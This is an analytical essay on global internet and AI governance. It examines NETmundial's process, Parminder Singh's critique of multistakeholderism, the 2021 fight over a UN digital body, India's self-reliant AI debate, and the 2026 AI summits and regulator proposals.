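*Extracting lessons from NETmundial* (Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt, 2016), written for the civil society network Association for Progressive Communications (APC), reconstructs how NETmundial worked. Brazil's internet steering committee, which includes both officials and non-officials, organised it with 1net, a new coalition of stakeholder groups. ICANN and other technical bodies helped pay for it.

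Anyone could submit proposals. CGI.br's *NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement* (2014) counts 188 contributions from 46 countries, though a quarter came from the United States and Brazil. A mixed executive committee turned them into a draft, which drew 1,370 online comments in a week. In São Paulo, speakers had two minutes each and queued at four microphones, one for governments and international organisations and three for everyone else. Two small groups then revised the text after hours, in a room where observers could follow the changes on a screen.

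Even the Just Net Coalition (2014) commended the organisers' openness in its first response, although it had to read the early draft on WikiLeaks and doubted that the contributions were representative.

Most of the trouble came at the end. Before the final session, a high-level committee of 27 people, about half of them from governments, reviewed the text and changed it. Brown and colleagues list four changes:

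- At ICANN's suggestion, the committee weakened a passage on separating the IANA functions from ICANN's policymaking.
- At the request of the United States, it deleted some text on mass surveillance.
- France obtained wording on the liability of online intermediaries that looked to some like a reference to copyright enforcement.
- Brazil added a reference to stakeholders' "respective roles and responsibilities".

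Attendees adopted the statement by acclamation. Russia, India and Cuba then criticised parts of it, as did the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 on behalf of some civil society participants.

In its response to the final text, the Just Net Coalition complained that vested interests had controlled key committees. It objected most to two copyright provisions, which it said business representatives had inserted very late, after an announcement that new issues needed consensus. One made the right to share information subject to the rights of "authors and creators as established in law". The other encouraged cooperation to deter illegal activity, which the coalition read as a euphemism for making internet providers police their users. The coalition also found the language on surveillance weak and complained that net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all traffic alike, had been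 left for later discussion. But it welcomed the text's reference to managing the internet in the public interest and the removal of the draft's support for equal footing among all participants.

The charge of corporate capture is only partly right. Jean-Christophe Nothias expected corporate delegates to fill more than 40% of the room in *For More Internet, and More Democracy, Forget NetMundial and ICANN* (ALAI, 2014), a hostile article published as the conference opened. But 14.4% of participants came from the private sector and 38.5% from governments. Business had three of the 27 seats on the high-level committee, and governments asked for three of the four late changes that Brown and colleagues list. ICANN, which had helped fund the meeting and supplied one of the meeting's co-chairs, asked for the other, on a question about its own powers. This was a plain conflict of interest and is the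 best evidence for the coalition's complaint about vested interests. The coalition also benefited from the late changes, which included a phrase it welcomed, Brazil's wording about "respective roles".

Civil society groups differed on how much this mattered. Internet Policy Review's *Moving multistakeholderism forward* argued that an equal chance to take part does not make decisions democratic, because without checks the process reproduces existing inequalities. It noted that a few powerful actors, governments in particular, had overridden widely supported text on surveillance, net neutrality and access to knowledge. CircleID's *A civil society perspective on NETmundial final outcome document* (2014) acknowledged the same losses but called it a significant advance that the statement mentioned such subjects at all, and described its human rights principles as "wonderful achievements". The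 losses support Singh's warning about unequal power, but leaving the decision to governments would not have saved the surveillance passage, which a government wanted removed.

Brown and colleagues also used a computer to compare 181 contributions with the final statement. Governments' contributions resembled it most, although the closest single match came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil society group. This is weak evidence of influence, because contributors who stick to language that governments have already agreed will match the result whether or not anyone read their contributions. The comparison would also barely register the addition of the single word "creators", which one interviewee thought had changed the whole meaning of the copyright provision.

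The survey had 167 usable replies, over a third of them from civil society and only 11% from governments. Most respondents liked the experiment, and 88% thought the committees had at least somewhat reinforced multistakeholder participation. They were much less happy with the drafting, which only 42% found transparent. Only 27% thought the drafting groups represented stakeholders equally, and 47% did not know who had written the first draft. About 35% thought business should have had less influence, and about 38% thought civil society should have had more.

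Most respondents also had no part in choosing their representatives on the committees. The choice of Chaturvedi as civil society co-chair was controversial enough to damage the meeting's credibility in India, Chaturvedi's own country. Indian groups were already divided over enhanced cooperation, so no one person could easily have spoken for them. Civil society also lacks the established process that governments have for naming delegates.

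Brown and colleagues interviewed only four people, whom they chose for their outspokenness. One, from a large civil society coalition in the global South, argued much as Singh does. This interviewee supported NETmundial as a one-time event but did not want it to become the way the world makes internet policy, because consensus gives powerful companies a veto. That risk is real, but the treaties Singh wants would also need consensus.

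### Whether governments still need a new body

In 2025, during the UN's twenty-year review of the WSIS, Lithuania, speaking for the Baltic states, proposed ending the discussion of enhanced cooperation. It argued that the 2016 handover of ICANN had dealt with the root cause, because no single government now had exclusive oversight of critical internet resources. It added that the debate on public policy should continue.

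Singh had in effect answered this in December 2016, two months after the handover, when he asked for a UN agency. His reasons by then concerned platforms and data more than the root zone. Hill (2016), writing for the Association for Proper Internet Governance, had also told the UN working group that the handover was not a good example of enhanced cooperation. The Tunis text supports Singh and Hill, since it calls for governments to develop public policy on the internet in general. Lithuania partly concedes the point by wanting the policy debate to continue.

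Lithuania's claim works better as an explanation of why the campaign lost momentum. Klimburg recalls that after the Snowden revelations, even some senior American technology executives expected the ITU to take over. Then the United States announced it would give up its role, and some diplomats considered the whole question solved.

According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, some states from the global South, Russia and others still wanted a larger role for governments in 2025, and this time sought a governmental track inside the IGF with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the IGF refused. A United Nations (2025) draft of 13 December still asked the IGF to work on "a segment" for dialogue among governments, open to all stakeholders. Four days later, governments adopted a version without the word "segment", so the IGF now has to work on a dialogue with no defined place in its programme.

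Besides making the IGF permanent, the UN General Assembly told it to report its outcomes to UN bodies, asked those bodies to take them into account, and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding. Iran complained that the text was weak on enhanced cooperation, the G77 group of developing countries and China wanted a larger role for governments, and India called the whole text unambitious. The next full review is due in 2035.

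The negotiations also bore out Chaturvedi's complaint about transparency. The UN consulted outsiders for months, but governments shut them out of the final talks. Even the advisory board set up to link them and governments could not send a silent observer. At NETmundial, outsiders could at least see who asked for the late changes.

Outsiders lobbied even though they were kept out of the room. When the United States threatened to force a vote on the text, leading American tech organisations wrote to the State Department in support of the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. The United States did not call the vote, though the letter may not have been the reason.

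Meanwhile, governments have started to make digital policy together one subject at a time. They are discussing digital taxes in negotiations on a UN tax convention and have set up a permanent UN mechanism on cyber security. A UN working group on data governance, which includes other stakeholders, is due to report by 2027. Singh's case for one central body is therefore weaker on these subjects than it was in 2016, but it is stronger on the market power of large technology companies, where the 2025 review produced only a general call to tackle concentration.

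## How Singh extended the critique to digital and AI governance

Singh was already applying this argument to artificial intelligence in December 2016, in the submission to the UN working group. He noted that British MPs had just urged their government to address AI's social, ethical and legal questions, and that a US government report called for AI systems to be open, understandable and governable. He added that even the programmer cannot explain how such a system reaches its results. Without a democratic forum of governments, Singh wrote, the world had to look to the Partnership on AI, a new private group "floated by the top six digital corporations". The Partnership planned to study AI and formulate best practices, improve public understanding and offer an open platform for discussion. Singh asked whether this work should properly be done by "democratic political mechanisms" instead.

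This repeats Singh's internet argument that companies are filling a gap governments have left, but the example doesn't fit it very well. The Partnership set out to share good practice and host discussions, not to make public policy in Singh's sense. The IGF does roughly the same, and Singh accepts companies as equals there. His complaint works better as an objection to who runs the discussion, since the IGF is a UN forum and the Partnership belonged to the industry. Best practices that the largest developers write for themselves can also become the default rules if no government writes others.

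### The 2021 dispute over a UN digital body

In 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. Its paragraph 93(a) proposed a "strategic and empowered" high-level body whose members would include governments, companies and others. The body would build on the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), the committee that plans the IGF's annual meeting. It would address urgent issues, follow up on the forum's discussions and relay policy recommendations to organisations able to act on them.

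Singh sent an open letter against the plan to a civil society mailing list on 5 March 2021. Sixteen organisations started the letter, including IT for Change and the Just Net Coalition. More than 170 groups had endorsed it by 9 March, according to ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance*, which reproduces the text. In *Big Tech governing Big Tech*, Singh (2021) warned that the planned body would become the top authority on global digital policy by default and that large technology companies would dominate it.

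The signatories argued that the new body would grow out of the IGF and take over the policymaking that the Tunis summit had left to governments. They said a UN working group on improving the IGF, on which Singh had sat, had already rejected many of the same ideas.

Formally, the body would have decided nothing, because its recommendations would go to other organisations. The signatories replied that the UN had no other body making digital norms, so people would treat its recommendations as global soft law. That argument is plausible, though a little awkward coming from IT for Change, which had earlier pushed for the IGF to issue recommendations itself. The signatories explained the difference in the letter's annex, saying they feared that a small committee would choose and shape the recommendations it passed on.

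Their argument about money was weaker. They said the body would rely largely on private funding and that the main proposal linked seats to financial support, with "more than a hint" of "pay to play". But the panel whose report led to the Roadmap had wanted contributions from everyone, including governments. The closest thing to a link was a MAG working group's view that senior members would have "a bigger incentive to consider funding the IGF Secretariat", which the group said would not be a requirement. "Pay to play" overstates this, although the hope that members will fund the secretariat does give the forum a reason to choose rich ones.

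The UN was consulting on the idea at the time and received 84 contributions. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Consultations on Paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, governments ranged from strong opposition to strong support, and civil society was also divided. Only business broadly agreed, and it wanted a body inside the MAG. Several business submissions suggested eight members, two from each stakeholder group. The most popular source of funding was the IGF's existing trust fund. Companies were therefore asking for a much more modest body than the signatories feared, though equal seats would still have given them formal equality with governments.

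Other civil society groups wanted to limit the body's powers without necessarily preventing its creation. In APC's *Consultations on the interpretation of paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap* (2021), sixteen organisations argued that the IGF mainly lacked resources and commitment. They included Access Now, the Internet Society and the Internet Governance Caucus, which Singh had once coordinated. The organisations asked the UN to weigh costs and benefits before creating a new body. They said any such body should be a peer of the MAG and should not take decisions on behalf of the IGF community. They shared the worry about the growing power of large technology companies, but their remedy was more multistakeholder participation.

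By November 2021 the high-level body had become the IGF "Leadership Panel", and the UN had published its terms of reference and a call for nominations. In a letter published by the Internet Governance Forum (2021), the MAG's chair, Anriette Esterhuysen, told Guterres that the MAG trusted the panel would complement its work. The campaign failed to stop the plan, but there is little sign that the panel became the top authority on digital policy, and in 2025 governments settled even the IGF's future among themselves.

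### Self-reliant AI for India

Singh's writing had meanwhile turned towards national policy. IT for Change lists a 2020 paper by Singh on breaking up large technology companies by separating their data, cloud and "intelligence" layers. In a policy brief that year, he and Anita Gurumurthy proposed a legal framework for treating much non-personal data as a commons. According to the World Economic Forum, Singh also served on the Indian government's expert committee on data governance.

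In an April 2023 *Hindustan Times* article, *An ‘Atmanirbhar’ AI Will Benefit India. Here’s Why*, Singh and Sharad Sharma called for "AI Swaraj", using the independence movement's word for self-rule. They argued that depending on foreign companies for the "intelligence" that runs a society would be more colonising than India's industrial dependence under British rule.

Singh and Sharma used the example of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank and financial regulator. It wanted AI to help supervise thousands of financial firms and had shortlisted seven foreign companies to build the system. Singh and Sharma objected that the winner would continuously receive very sensitive financial data. They said contracts usually restrict only the removal of personal data, but anonymised data also reveals patterns that could give foreign firms an unfair advantage or be used as a weapon by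 a hostile state. They also expected models developed in the United States to carry American assumptions into Indian regulation, and argued that an institution can hardly stop using a system once it depends on it.

They wanted the bank to keep overall control in-house and divide the work among several contractors. They praised the European Central Bank for keeping a list of approved consultants, including foreign ones, and choosing among them by how sensitive each task was. This is sensible advice on buying software and does not amount to technological isolation. The claim about bias is less convincing, because a system trained in India on Indian records could reproduce Indian prejudices just as closely.

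Self-reliance is also much harder further down the supply chain. AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* found in early 2024 that India was far from able to make the advanced chips AI needs. Its public AI supercomputer had 656 such chips, while the machines Meta and Microsoft used to train their models had more than 10,000. The government proposed a cluster of 25,000 chips in partnership with private companies, which the institute thought would largely preserve the existing distribution of power.

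The article does not cover global AI forums. Singh has made no known public statement on the AI summits, the UN's scientific panel on AI or its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so what follows applies the older argument to them.

IT for Change has continued to work on AI governance, and in February 2026 it helped convene a roundtable alongside the New Delhi AI summit. Two of its researchers, Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026), drew on the roundtable for an issue brief, *AI Governance from the South*. They argue that voluntary codes and ethical principles have taken the place of enforceable law, and that regulators concentrate too much on banning particular dangerous uses. They propose "baselines", minimum conditions on labour, ecology, public accountability and the sharing of economic value that would apply from the start of a system's development. For AI markets, these include competition rules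 that take effect before a company has done damage, and fair access to computing power and data.

The brief also raises a problem for advocates of self-reliance. It argues that the structure of the AI market closes off any meaningful route to domestic capability, because most governments cannot build infrastructure on the necessary scale. A central bank that follows Singh and Sharma's advice to manage its contractors better may still end up renting foreign chips.

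### New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first in the global South, after government summits in Bletchley (England), Seoul and Paris. It was also far more open, with 600,000 recorded participants, compared with just over a thousand in Paris and a hundred at Bletchley, according to Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026). The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) praised it as an "inclusive, democratic space" that put the priorities of developing countries at the centre.

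Others found the openness superficial. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the organisers did not let civil society in on the day the prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke to heads of state and company executives. They say the lasting image was of Modi holding hands with the heads of mostly American technology companies. The official programme included working groups and civil society sessions, but these had little connection to the decisions. More than 90 countries signed the final declaration, but its commitments are voluntary and there is no mechanism to track them.

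These complaints support Singh's warning about corporate dominance, but they raise doubts about his remedy, because the summit was run by the Indian government, which had proposed CIRP. The companies did not need a vote to have influence, since the host was eager to be photographed with them. Singh could reply that CIRP would have had standing advisory groups, whereas each AI summit has its own procedure. Hickok and colleagues do blame the lack of a secretariat and of a settled way to handle outside contributions. Standing groups would have helped civil society get a hearing, but would not have reduced Modi's interest in the chief executives.

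Hickok and colleagues want more multistakeholder participation, including in setting the agenda and making decisions. They call for bringing stakeholders together "on equal footing", meaning equality among all kinds of participant. Two of the four work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with academics and human rights groups, so they are not hostile to companies taking part. But they describe "non-state and non-corporate actors" as shut out, and nobody in the article worries that companies had too little influence. Singh also wants civil society to participate deeply. The remaining disagreement is about whether civil society should share in the final decision, and whether anyone could give it that share without offering companies the same.

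### Geneva and the American alternative

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance came out of the Global Digital Compact, which governments agreed in 2024. Its design revived the argument over multistakeholder governance. During the negotiations, Global Partners Digital (2025) complained that one draft proposed a fully multistakeholder Dialogue but the next moved away from this. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue in August 2025 as a space for governments and stakeholders to deliberate, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*.

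El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The United States did not attend. Aneja and Gupta (2026) record in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half the written suggestions in the consultations beforehand came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The news agency ANI reported in *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026) that India's minister of state for external affairs called the UN the appropriate platform for building consensus on AI.

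Aneja and Gupta welcomed the breadth of the consultation but found that discussions of harm seldom identified the companies or governments responsible. Military AI and domestic surveillance were largely missing. The Dialogue also has no binding power. Aneja and Gupta want it to work towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits, and to have a formal route for evidence from civil society and affected communities. The US government, which has the most influence over the AI industry, did not attend. Its absence suggests how hard these changes would be to achieve, and makes equality among governments worth little to Ghana.

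A week later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a quite different arrangement, an American standards body for the most advanced models. It would be based on FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers, who fund it, under a federal regulator's supervision. AI companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within three days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

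The objection that Singh's allies raised too readily in 2021 does apply to this plan, because the regulated companies would pay for the regulator. Federal supervision makes the plan less like self-regulation than the Partnership on AI was. For everyone outside the United States, though, it resembles ICANN before 2016 in that only one government would oversee it.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, would go further and create a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Such an agency would address much of the worry about companies regulating themselves, but it would not make governments more equal. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), both men and a third AI leader it compared them with want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

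Developing countries have other offers, but not obviously better ones. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, notes that China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a rival cooperation body for the global South on 17 July. The United States also leads Pax Silica, an alliance on chips, computing power and minerals that admits countries according to their political alignment. Schoemaker argues that states without leading AI companies are being asked to pick somebody else's system. Singh said something close to this about the OECD in 2016, but there are now several such clubs. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, likewise found in *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025) that developed countries dominate AI governance initiatives and that a few companies largely control the technology. UNCTAD asked governments to lead, with multistakeholder cooperation.

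### Who has the expertise

Companies have a stronger claim to take part in governing AI than they had for the internet. Much of the knowledge needed to run the domain name system lay with non-profits and open associations of engineers, and anyone could read the protocols. Companies control the most advanced AI models and the machines behind them, and employ most of the specialists. Shobhit S. and Sanjay cite a figure showing that private companies employ over two-thirds of AI researchers, whereas in 2001 their share was below half. They cite it to criticize concentrated power, but it also means that diplomats could not examine a new model without help. Testing a model takes a lot of hardware. The technology site SiliconANGLE reported that Hassabis would have the private sector supply most of that hardware and most of the technical staff, while a board of independent experts directed the work.

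This is a strong argument for getting companies to cooperate but a weak one for giving them a vote, since a regulator can require a company to hand over a model, answer questions and pay for tests without letting it decide the result. Amodei's proposal rests on the same assumption. A regulator that borrows experts and computers from the companies it inspects may still come to adopt their views, and a board of outsiders only partly protects against this.

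The lack of expertise is a bigger problem for the idea of a UN agency. The United States can compel American companies to open their models to inspectors. A UN agency could do so only if the US government agreed, and it would need the Chinese government's agreement to inspect Chinese companies' models. Without that agreement, it would depend on what companies chose to show it, even if its member governments were equal.

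Smaller governments do have some power as customers. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue could help them with procurement standards, disclosure requirements and systems for reporting incidents. India's central bank could use these without a treaty. It could refuse to sign a contract that gave a foreign supplier control of its supervisory system, which is what Singh and Sharma were asking for in 2023.
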